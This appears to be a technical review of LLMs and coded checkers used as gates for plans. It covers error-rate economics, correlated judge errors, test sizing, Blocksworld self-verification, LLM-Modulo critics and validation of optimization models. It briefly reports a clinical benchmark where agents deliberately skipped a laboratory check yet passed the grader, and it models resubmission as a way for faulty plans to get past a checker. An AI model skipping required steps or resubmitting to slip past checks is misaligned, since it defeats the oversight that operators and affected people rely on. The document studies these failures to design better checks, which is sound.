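Let $L$ be the loss from releasing a faulty plan instead of fixing it at the gate, $h$ the cost of a false alarm (mostly staff time and delay), and $c$ the cost of running the check on one plan. The check is worth running if

$$pdL > (1-p)fh + c$$

Suppose a false alarm costs \$20 and a check costs 10 cents. Over 1,000 plans, Checker A causes 95 false alarms, which cost \$1,900 in staff time, and the checks cost another \$100. It prevents 40 losses, so it pays for itself if a faulty plan costs more than \$50. Checker B pays for itself only if a faulty plan costs more than \$86, and at that point A is the better choice. If only one plan in 1,000 were faulty, A would pay for itself only if a faulty plan cost more than about \$2,600, because it would cause about 125 false alarms for each fault it caught.

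Collot and colleagues recommend comparing judges by balanced accuracy, the average of $d$ and $1-f$, which is 85% for Checker A and 58% for B. Balanced accuracy is much better than plain accuracy, but it gives both error rates equal weight regardless of how much harm each kind of error does. In another of their cases, one judge caught 40 of 200 violations with no false alarms, and the other caught 50 with 20 false alarms. Balanced accuracy is slightly higher for the second judge. At a release gate, the second judge's ten extra catches outweigh its 20 false alarms only if a missed fault does more than twice as much harm as a false alarm.

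### Asking again and planning again

Suppose a scheduler keeps resubmitting the same faulty plan to Checker A. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that A flags the plan all $n$ times is $d^n$, so the chance of at least one pass is $1-d^n$. With four tries, that is $1-0.8^4$, or 59%. If staff gave every flagged plan up to four tries, about 30 of the 50 faulty plans would go out, and the residual error rate would rise from 1.2% to 3.0%. Nearly all the sound plans would also pass, so staff might well think the extra tries were an improvement.

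In practice, an LLM's verdicts on the same item are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times per answer. On the balanced half of their benchmark, the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. They calculate the number of independent verdicts that $N$ correlated ones are worth as

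$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

Correlation between verdicts makes resubmission less dangerous. Zhang and Martinez model it by giving each item its own chance of approval, so that some faulty items nearly always pass and others almost never do. If Checker A followed that model, a faulty plan's chance of passing at least once in four tries would be 36% at $\rho$ = 0.50 and 22% at $\rho$ = 0.93, compared with 20% for a single try. Editing a note in the plan before each try may make the verdicts less correlated and so raise the chance of a pass.

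Because a checker's repeated verdicts are correlated, their agreement is also weak evidence that they are right. Zhang and Martinez estimated error rates from repeated verdicts as if the verdicts were independent, and the estimates were too low in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

Replanning from scratch is different, because each new plan may be sound. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system that generates fresh, independent candidates until a fallible verifier accepts one. The chance that the accepted candidate is wrong equals the residual error rate above, however many tries it took. With Checker A it stays at 1.2%, because each faulty plan is checked only once.

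An optimizer may not meet the independence condition. If it runs again on the same data, it will often return the same plan or one with the same fault. A roster that includes a nurse who has left will probably still include that nurse on the next run. Replanning helps with this kind of fault only if someone corrects the data first.

Some planning problems are also harder than others. Suppose that in a week with many staff absences, 90% of the planner's rosters are faulty. Checker A would then accept a roster after 3.7 tries on average, and two-thirds of the accepted rosters would be faulty. A plan that passes after many rejections is therefore more likely to be faulty than one that passes early.

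Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in computer code. They had LLMs write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then ran a much larger set to find false passes. Problems that needed more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. When they applied a penalty for each false pass, the best limit was often fewer than ten attempts, even if they ignored the compute each attempt used. This is a reason for a release gate to send the problem to a person after two or three rejected plans.

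### Why extra checkers help less than independence predicts

Suppose the gate holds a plan if either of two checkers flags it, and both have Checker A's error rates. If their errors are independent, both miss a fault with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the detection rate rises to 96%. The false-alarm rate also rises, to $1-0.9^2$ = 19%. With three checkers and a majority vote, the detection rate would be 89.6% and the false-alarm rate only 2.8%. (A minority veto, where fewer than half the votes can block a plan, falls in between.)

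These figures are too optimistic if some faults are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 40 of the 50 faults are obvious, and each checker misses them 5% of the time, while ten are subtle, and each checker misses them 80% of the time. One checker still misses ten faults on average. Two checkers both miss 6.5, not the two that independence predicts, and three all miss about five instead of 0.4. If $m$ is the chance of missing a particular fault, the share that two such checkers both miss is

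$$E[m^2] = (E[m])^2 + \text{Var}(m)$$

The variance term is the extra cost of uneven difficulty, and it arises even if the checkers share no data or code.

Software engineers encountered this problem decades ago in *N-version programming*, which runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of human programmers. They ran 48 programs written to the same specification on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

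Asking the same LLM several times helps much less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. The models judged texts, not plans. In three datasets, LLMBar (419 deliberately tricky pairs), PandaLM (894 pairs) and Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs), they chose the better of two responses. In a fourth, they graded 200 technical answers on three levels.

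Yang and colleagues sampled one model several times and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because taking the majority of independent votes makes a judge that is usually wrong less accurate.

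Their *beta-binomial* model predicts these results from two numbers, the accuracy $a$ of a single verdict and the correlation $\rho$. Each item has its own probability $q$ of a correct verdict, with

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(as,\ (1-a)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

A high $\rho$ makes $s$ small, which puts most items near $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, where further votes just repeat the first. The probability of a correct majority among $K$ votes is then

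$$\sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}\,E\big[q^k(1-q)^{K-k}\big]$$

The model's median error was 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8 and 9.3 points. If Checker A's verdicts on faulty plans had a correlation of 0.7, taking the majority of three verdicts would raise its detection rate from 80% to only 80.5%, compared with 89.6% if the verdicts were independent.

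Switching to a newer or larger model did not reliably help either. The second-smallest Qwen3 model was clearly more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena, but accuracy did not change significantly from one MiniMax release to the next. The stronger judges were less biased, though MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places.

When a weak and a strong judge debated, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 points over the first round. But the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for response A and kept no record of them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from debating. One of the best pairs, Qwen3-4B with GLM-5.1, reached 89.7%, while GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%.

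Yang and colleagues found that juries of models from different companies also fell short of the independence prediction. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the same formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$ the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independence predicts about 0.02%. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different families.

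Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, which could explain some of the shared errors. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A gate's false approvals depend on how often its checkers miss the same fault. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) measured shared misses with three small models that judged factual claims, some with a wrong number or name inserted. The average correlation between two models' misses was about 0.4 for wrong numbers. If two copies of Checker A had that correlation, they would both miss 10.4% of faults, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. On false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three models approved a wrong number 3.1 times as often as independence predicts, and a wrong name 18 times as often. Sending only split verdicts to a person would not catch any of these errors, because the models agree.

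Giving the same three models a trusted reference text for each claim eliminated the unanimous false approvals, partly because the references directly contradicted the inserted errors. On a more realistic set of scientific claims, giving the models published abstracts reduced unanimous false approvals from 10 of 190 to none. This suggests that independent data, such as actual bus ridership, would help a checker of plans more than another model reading the same file.

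References can also mislead a checker. Checking every claim against a reference raised the panel's false approval rate on self-contradictory claims from 1.3% to 13.8%. Zhou and Lin avoid this by using references only to re-examine claims the panel has already approved, so the second check can overturn an approval but not grant one. In their main tests, this was worthwhile if a reference cost less than a threshold that ranged from 16% to 42% of the loss from a false approval, depending on the type of error.

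### How large an acceptance test should be

A company that wants to rely on a checker needs to measure its miss rate, $1-d$. Suppose it tests the checker on $n$ faulty plans and the checker flags them all. If the true miss rate were $m$, this would happen with probability $(1-m)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, set this probability equal to a chosen risk of error $\alpha$ to obtain an upper limit:

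$$m_u = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is 0.05, and the smallest $n$ that brings the limit below 1% is 299. Bringing it below 5% requires 59 faults. With no misses, the limit is roughly $3/n$. If the checker misses one fault, the company needs 473 faults in total to support the same 1% limit.

A checker can meet the required miss rate and still be likely to fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 299 faulty plans. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about a quarter of the time. Checker A would miss about 60 of the plans. The company also has to test the checker on sound plans, because a checker that flags everything would catch every faulty one.

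The limit applies only to faults like those in the test. ASTM, which publishes industrial standards, requires a random sample from the process in question for this kind of calculation. A test made up of wrong totals doesn't measure how often the checker overlooks missed rest periods. Near-copies of a fault also provide less evidence than the same number of independent faults. If 300 test faults are 30 faults with ten variations each, and the checker's verdicts on variations of the same fault have a correlation of 0.8, the test provides only about as much evidence as 37 independent faults. Zero misses would then support a limit of roughly 8%.

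If 5% of plans are faulty, people would have to review about 6,000 plans to find 299 with natural faults, so most companies will have to plant some faults.

The mix of faults can also change after the test. Zhou and Lin's diagnostic classed a panel as safe on self-contradictory claims because the panel rarely approved false ones. When Zhou and Lin replaced those claims with claims containing wrong numbers, the panel approved 43% of the false claims. Conformal methods use labelled cases to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, but that guarantee typically also depends on future cases resembling past ones.

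The company can measure the residual error rate more directly, without planting faults, by having people review a random sample of released plans. If they find no faults in 299 plans, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This assumes that the reviewers notice any faults present, and it applies only to the period and model version sampled.

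## Experiments on false approval of faulty plans

Researchers can count false approvals exactly in planning puzzles because a sound verifier can check every plan. In *Blocksworld*, the best known of these puzzles, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. The verifier VAL checks each plan action by action and rejects it if an action breaks the rules or the final stacks are wrong.

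### GPT-4 as a checker

The experiment in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* used GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, both to write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and to check them. When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it wrote another with the criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The plan validator VAL then checked the 100 final plans. GPT-4 had approved 54 of the 55 valid plans, but also 38 of the 45 invalid ones.

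Without any check, 40 of GPT-4's 100 plans were valid. The increase to 55 with a language model as the checker may be due as much to the extra attempts as to the checking. When VAL did the checking instead, 88 final plans were valid.

Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, weigh the benefits of checking the final plans with GPT-4 against the drawbacks. The 100 checks would stop seven invalid plans and one valid one, which could be worthwhile if an invalid plan did enough damage. But GPT-4's approval was very weak evidence that a plan was valid, since 41% of the plans it approved were invalid, compared with 45% of all the final plans.

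The false approval rate of 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 approved an invalid plan on first reading it. The loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 approved a plan, so nearly all the final plans were ones it had approved. It wrote 3.48 plans per problem on average, so it also rejected about 250 earlier plans, which the 84% rate doesn't count. If all of those were invalid, GPT-4 approved only 13% of the invalid plans it read.

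A 2024 follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, supports the lower figure. GPT-4 judged 500 Blocksworld plans and approved 18.6% of the invalid ones. If it also rejected 15.5% of valid plans, and 60% of plans were invalid to begin with, about 25% of the plans it approved would be invalid. The share was higher in the loop, probably because GPT-4 wrote one invalid plan after another for the hard problems, and a single false approval ended the search.

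### When the checker rejects nearly everything

The 2024 study also covered three other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, so that putting down a block becomes "succumb". The last three columns show the share of 100 problems solved with no check, with GPT-4 as the checker, and with a sound verifier that pointed out the first error:

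| Puzzle | Invalid answers approved | Valid answers rejected | No check | GPT-4 check | Sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10.4%) | 213 of 1,029 (20.7%) | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 25 of 382 (6.5%) | 113 of 118 (95.8%) | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (18.6%) | 24 of 155 (15.5%) | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97.1%) | 4% | 0% | 8% |

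In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, false alarms were a much larger problem than false approvals. GPT-4 often rejected its own correct answer and replaced it with a worse one. Its false approval rates on these puzzles were low because it approved almost nothing. Of the 30 colourings it did approve, 25 (83%) were wrong, compared with 76% of all the colourings it judged.

GPT-4's verdicts sometimes contradicted its own calculations. Given expressions that equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but judged only 79.1% correct. Code that runs before a plan is released can catch such contradictions if the checker must report both its calculated value and its verdict.

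The sound verifiers helped mainly by recognizing valid answers. When the researchers repeated the original prompt up to 25 times, with no criticism, until the verifier accepted an answer, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 problems and 44% of the colouring problems. Blocksworld was a partial exception, as GPT-4 solved 60% of problems there when the verifier reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also named the first error.

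### Letting coded critics decide

The Arizona State University group behind both studies concluded that LLMs should propose plans and sound verifiers should decide whether to accept them. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested this design, called LLM-Modulo, on four scheduling tasks. An LLM proposes a schedule, and coded critics check it. For a trip through several cities, one critic checks the length of each stay, another checks that the flights exist, and a third checks that the traveller is in the right city for each event. If any critic finds a fault, the LLM tries again, for up to ten rounds.

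| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free calendar slot | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The system often fails to find a schedule, but its main attraction is that it never releases one that a critic has rejected. Gundawar and colleagues make the stronger claim that every output is guaranteed correct, which is true only if the critics check everything that matters. In the meeting task, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic checks only times and places, so it would apparently accept a feasible schedule that left out half the friends.

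The critics in these tests were also unusually good, because they came from the benchmarks' own code for evaluating answers. But three of the four tasks came from Google's Natural Plan, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports several problems with that benchmark's reference answers.

Bohnet, Kamienny and other researchers at Google DeepMind object that most planning tasks of interest have no such verifier. Their paper, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), gives holiday trips and meetings as examples of tasks that people usually describe in ordinary language. Samani and Atkeson add that a validator checks only the property it encodes. A plan can satisfy every rule in Blocksworld and still fail when a real robot tries to carry it out.

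The 2024 study partly acknowledges this point. It predicts that real applications will combine many partial critics, each checking what it can, and treat a plan as verified when they all approve it, although all of them may lack the same rule.

This matters a lot for numerical planners, because an optimizer that works properly already enforces its encoded constraints. A second program with the same rules would mostly catch software bugs and later changes to the plan. The remaining faults tend to come from wrong data and missing rules. VAL would not help with those, and the Blocksworld experiments did not test whether an LLM would.

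An LLM can help write the missing rules. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write critics for their scheduling tasks, and after small corrections these matched the existing critics. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into coded rules for AI agents. The system's automatic checks found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. These checks don't use the policy text, so they can't detect a well-formed rule that misstates the policy.

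Experiments on AI agents suggest that coded rules and LLMs catch different faults. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted 416 faults in records of agents carrying out clinical tasks. A rule-based checker caught 71% of them, and a majority vote of LLM judges caught 87%. Using both caught 97%, but also produced the false alarms of both.

The same study shows how a correct result can hide a missing step. The benchmark's original grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had deliberately skipped a laboratory check. The rule-based checker flagged nine of the 587 ordinary runs that the grader had accepted. In those nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision. A numerical plan could have the same defect if the planner had used last month's data but the quantities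 happened to be right.

### How far the error rates have fallen

GPT-4's results are a poor guide to later models. Even with models from 2024, a better prompt made a large difference. Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules of the puzzle and told it to go through the plan one action at a time, looking up each action's preconditions, checking that they held, and writing out the resulting state. In one published example, the model correctly rejected a plan because its ninth step picked up a block that had another block on top.

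On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, the share of valid final plans rose from 49.8% without the check to 85.5% with it, and to 91.5% when VAL was used instead. The gap between the check and VAL was wider on problems with three to seven blocks. Gemini reached 79.5% on these with its own check and 92.7% with VAL. False approvals were still the most common checking error, and false alarms were very rare.

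Most of the improvement came from making the model check each step. In a separate test with 1,000 problems, the full instructions raised accuracy from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 74.4% when the checking prompt left out the rules of the puzzle, and 64.0% when it also left out the three-part procedure. When the prompt also dropped the requirement to check every action and only asked the model to verify the plan by reasoning, accuracy rose to just 57.5%.

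Bohnet and colleagues also tried collecting several verdicts on each plan. Taking the majority of five raised accuracy from 79.7% to 84.6%. Using two verdicts and rejecting the plan if either was a rejection did about as well, at 84.5%. This rule is sensible when the usual error is approving faulty plans.

By 2025, a reasoning model could check plans of this kind almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 judge plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark by the Arizona State group. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time, even at its low reasoning setting. The published rates imply that it approved one of about 208 invalid plans and rejected one of about 283 valid ones. GPT-4o approved only about 3% of the invalid plans, but it rejected 32% of the valid ones.

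The false approval rate on this type of puzzle has fallen from 18.6% for GPT-4 to about 0.5% for GPT-5, although the plans and prompts were different. One miss in 208 is consistent with a true rate as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The latest models also do very well at checking calculations.

Ramani and colleagues also tried to get a formal guarantee by having the LLM translate each plan into a mathematical model for a verification program. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy to 95.89%, and another 6.87% of plans received no verdict because the translation was unusable. Some translations passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. Even if the verification program is sound, its guarantee covers only the translation, and *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that nobody has verified that such translations are faithful.

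Longer and more realistic plans are still harder. *SIMMER* (2026) tests executable plans for failures, including latent ones that do not appear immediately. Asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to criticize and revise their own plans cut failures by more than 40%, but GPT-5.4 still averaged 1.62 failures per plan. The same request had little effect on weaker models' plans or made them worse. Having the models simulate the consequences of their steps worked much better, removing 69% to 72% of latent failures for the two strong models. These figures reflect both finding and fixing faults, so they don't show how often a checker alone would detect them.

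### Faulty steps in household plans

Many faults in real plans do not break any formal rule. Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, asked LLMs to find unnecessary, contradictory or missing steps in 100 recordings of household tasks. People had controlled the simulated robot, so no LLM had written these sequences. The researchers labelled the 1,408 recorded actions by hand and compared four LLMs with a rule-based checker:

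| Checker | Faulty steps found | Flagged steps that were really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| Rule-based checker | 22% | 71% |

Each LLM found at least three times as many faulty steps as the rules did. The LLMs were good at detecting actions that made no sense in context, such as switching off a microwave that was not on or picking up a remote control while cooking. They also detected when someone had sliced the bread but never made the sandwich.

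The LLMs tended to miss faults that involved steps far apart, as when someone picked up an object long before using it. They also raised false alarms about necessary preparation. In a table-setting task, a judge flagged the second plate as a repetition of the first. Both weaknesses could affect a check of a roster or a delivery route, where a problem may depend on entries hundreds of lines apart and much of the repetition is deliberate. Using code to group related entries before the LLM reads them should help.

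These percentages refer to individual steps, so they don't directly give the rate of false approvals for whole plans. If o4-mini had an independent 80% chance of finding each faulty step, it would flag at least one fault in a plan with three faulty steps 99% of the time, but it would find all three only 51% of the time, so someone who corrected only the flagged steps before releasing the plan would often leave a fault in it.

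A second LLM then revised each sequence, and the judge checked it again, for up to five rounds. The paper's summary reports "up to 90% recall and 100% precision", but no pairing of judge and reviser achieved both. O4-mini found 90% of the faulty steps when DeepSeek-R1 made the revisions, but 20% of its flags were wrong. As the judge, DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but found at most 68% of the faulty steps. Gemini 2.5, judging its own revisions, had the best balance. It found 89% of the faulty steps, and 99% of its flags were correct.

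In their conference poster, Hariharan and colleagues describe 96.5% of the plans as fixed within three rounds. In the paper, they measured only whether the sequence had stopped changing, which also happens when the judge misses the remaining faults.

### Agreeableness and the minority veto

The clearest evidence of a bias towards approval comes from an experiment on feedback about code rather than plans. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 366 incorrect Python programs written by high-school students. LLMs wrote comments on the mistakes, and 14 models judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts had labelled the comments from six of the models that wrote them, and these labels served as the correct answers.

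Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Jain and colleagues call this pattern *agreeableness*. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so missing most of them had little effect on overall accuracy. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything. About 6% of the comments it approved would be invalid, compared with 7.5% of all comments.

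Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest detection rate, at 53.5%, but it rejected 16.2% of the valid comments, more than any other model. The models tested included several from 2025 but none from 2026, so current models may do better.

A majority vote of all 14 models caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A *minority veto*, in which any four models could reject a comment, caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. The threshold of four worked best on these comments, and a company would need its own labelled examples to choose a threshold.

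More than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 models, so no threshold would have caught them. Letting any single model veto a comment would have caught nearly all the rest. But it could also have blocked as many as 42% of the valid comments, because the models unanimously recognized only 58% of them.

The veto handled missing verdicts well. These made up 9.7% of the judges' output before the researchers repaired the data. The veto counts only explicit objections, so a missing verdict has no effect. At a release gate, however, this rule would fail open. If ten of the 14 models were unavailable, the gate would hold a plan only if all four remaining models objected. A company that uses a veto should therefore also require a minimum number of usable verdicts.

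Jain and colleagues got their best results from a statistical correction that uses human labels to estimate each judge's error rates. Given labelled comments from five models, it estimated what share of a sixth model's comments were valid, with an error of at most 1.2 percentage points. This could help a company estimate how many of its plans are faulty, but it does not identify which plans to hold back.

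It is unclear how well the approval rates carry over to plans. Judging a comment on a student's program requires working out what the student intended, and several different comments can be valid. Checking a roster against a rest rule takes much less interpretation. The experiment is a better guide to checks that also involve interpreting someone's reasons, such as whether a note in the file justifies an unusual order.

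### Why checkers approve too much

"Agreeableness" only describes the two error rates. If LLMs tended to agree, GPT-4 should also have approved most of the answers in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, but it rejected nearly all of them. GPT-4 may instead have been judging whether a plan looked normal. A faulty Blocksworld plan looks much like a valid one, whereas every plan in Mystery Blocksworld looks strange.

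The group behind the 2024 study gives a broader version of this explanation. Checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding one. For example, a short program can check a colouring by looking at each connection once. The group argues that this advantage doesn't help an LLM if it works by something like approximate retrieval from its training text. The argument fits GPT-4's results quite well, but as a general claim about LLMs it is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's near-perfect score on PlanBench.

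Superficial reading is the explanation for false approval with the best experimental support. In Bohnet and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit of checking came from the three-part procedure and the instruction to verify each action. *trajectory-judge* (2026) reports a similar effect for a 14-billion-parameter model that reviewed the work of AI agents. When the model judged only the outcome, it flagged 45% of the faults that the paper classes as silent and 33% of the faultless runs. When it had to check every step, it flagged 77% of the silent faults and none of 100 faultless runs. If the model had only become stricter, it would have raised more false alarms, so the instruction must have made it better at telling faulty runs from faultless ones.

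However, checking each step does not make the reasoning reliable. In the example from Bohnet and colleagues, Gemini correctly approved the final plan, but its notes listed the same block as both clear and not clear. Conversely, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that models trained on valid plans sometimes distinguished valid from invalid actions in their internal activity, but the probabilities they gave to the actions did not reflect the difference. Some wrong approvals may therefore happen because the model fails to use information it already has.

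Another possibility is that a checker cannot judge an answer to a problem it could not solve. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* raises this as a risk whenever the checker is no better at the task than the planner. For a numerical plan, whether this matters depends on what the checker is asked. An LLM can see that one nurse has only eight hours' rest between shifts even if it could not build a roster for all 200 nurses. To know whether a cheaper roster exists, it would have to solve the problem or rely on a solver.

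Shared blind spots could also explain why GPT-4 approved so many of its own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes errors that an LLM is prone to make and that its checker nearly always misses. But shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in Jain and colleagues' experiment also approved invalid comments from other companies' models.

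Optimizers and LLMs make different kinds of mistakes, so an LLM checker is less likely to share an optimizer's blind spots unless both use the same faulty data. But the optimizer's faults may be harder to see, since they appear in plans that satisfy every encoded constraint. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* recommends measuring a checker on the planner's own errors instead of artificial ones. A company's best test cases are therefore the faulty plans its own planner has produced, even if it has only a few dozen.

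## Tests on solver solutions and numerical calculations

### Faults a solver cannot report

A solver's answer can satisfy every constraint in its model and still break a rule that nobody put into the model. Zadorojniy, Wasserkrug and Farchi (2025), in *An Agent-Based Framework for the Automatic Validation of Mathematical Optimization Models*, describe a small factory that makes $x$ gearbox housings and $y$ mounting brackets per shift. The profit is \$120 on a housing and \$90 on a bracket. Each item takes one of the eight inspection hours in a shift. A housing also takes two machine-hours and a bracket one, out of ten. The problem is to

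maximize $120x + 90y$ subject to $x + y \le 8$, $2x + y \le 10$ and $x, y \ge 0$.

The best plan is two housings and six brackets, for a profit of \$780. If someone leaves out the inspection limit, the solver returns ten brackets, a profit of \$900 and the status OPTIMAL. That plan needs ten hours of inspection in an eight-hour shift, but the solver's output doesn't show this. A person or an LLM has to compare the plan with the description of the factory to notice the problem.

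The same omission can also be harmless for a while. If the profits were \$140 and \$60, the best plan would be five housings, with or without the inspection limit. A checker should approve that plan, even though the model is wrong and will produce a bad plan when prices change. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), specialists labeled 6,292 models and solver programs written by LLMs. Among the models whose answer matched the known optimum, up to 31.1% misstated the problem, depending on the LLM. Approving one plan therefore doesn't validate the model behind it, so every plan has to be checked.

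Wang and colleagues measured how often such models give wrong answers. They had GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 write models for 100 scheduling, routing and packing problems, and ran the models on 4,577 sets of data. When the LLMs wrote for a standard solver through Python, between 11% and 16% of the answers that came back were wrong. The audit covered the 12 problems with the most answers that broke the reference model's constraints. It sorted 750 wrong answers by cause:

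| Cause | Wrong answers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | 282 (38%) | One or two rules from a long description never reached the model |
| Mismatched output format | 270 (36%) | In a kidney exchange, the model showed an unmatched pair as matched with itself, which the verifier rejected |
| Wrong type of problem | 120 (16%) | The model made a buyer visit every city, although the description allowed skipping some |
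| Misread special value | 78 (10%) | A fuel cost of 0 meant a free move, but the model treated it as no road |

The paper's counts for the 12 problems add up to 736, not 750, so the shares are approximate. Some of the 270 format errors may be sound plans in an unexpected notation, but people who receive such plans could also misread the notation.

The type of modelling mistake affects what a checker can find. If a rule is missing, the solver can choose a plan that breaks it, and a careful reader can see the violation in the plan. An unnecessary rule, such as requiring a buyer to visit every city, may produce a tour that is legal but longer than necessary. A checker would have to know that a shorter tour exists to object to it.

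All three LLMs gave wrong answers to five of the 12 problems. Wang and colleagues take these shared failures as strong evidence that the fault lies in the problem descriptions rather than in any one LLM. A checker that reads the same description may well misread it the same way. Giving the LLMs up to four rounds to repair their models automatically did not eliminate these failures, because a model with a missing rule runs normally and produces no error message to act on.

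### Reading the solver's answer

Opt-Verifier looks for these faults in the solver's answer. The check has four steps:

1. An LLM writes an optimization model from the problem description $D$, and a solver returns the answer $x$.
2. An interpreter, which is another call to the LLM, receives $x$ and $D$ and describes in plain language what the answer means.
3. An evaluator compares this description with $D$ and looks for logical or mathematical errors. It returns a comment and a score of 1 for a valid answer or 0 for an invalid one.
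4. If the score is 0, the LLM uses the comment to rewrite the model.

In the factory example with the missing inspection limit, the interpreter might write that the plan makes ten brackets and needs ten hours of inspection. The evaluator should then flag that the shift has only eight hours.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example with warehouses. Let $y_i$ be 1 if warehouse $i$ is open and 0 if not, and let $x_{ij}$ be the amount it sends to customer $j$. The correct constraint is

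$$\sum_j x_{ij} \le \text{capacity}_i \cdot y_i$$

so a closed warehouse can send nothing. LLMs often leave out $y_i$. The evaluator noticed that warehouse 5 was closed but was supplying 90 units to a customer, and suggested that a constraint linking the two was missing. One line of code could have caught this, but only if someone had thought to write it.

The evaluator's prompt also includes the question of whether a better solution exists. An LLM can seldom answer that without a solver. In *ORSMT*, a reproduction of the system rejected an optimal assignment because of an addition error. A company with a reliable optimizer should probably drop that question and have the LLM check only whether the plan follows the rules and makes sense.

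Liu and colleagues ran Opt-Verifier with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on five benchmarks. They also removed its parts one at a time on four of these. The table gives the share of problems for which each version found the optimal solution:

| Benchmark | Problems | GPT-4o-mini alone | Without the solution check | Full system | Gain from the solution check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 289 | 64.6% | 91.8% | 96.5% | 4.7 points |
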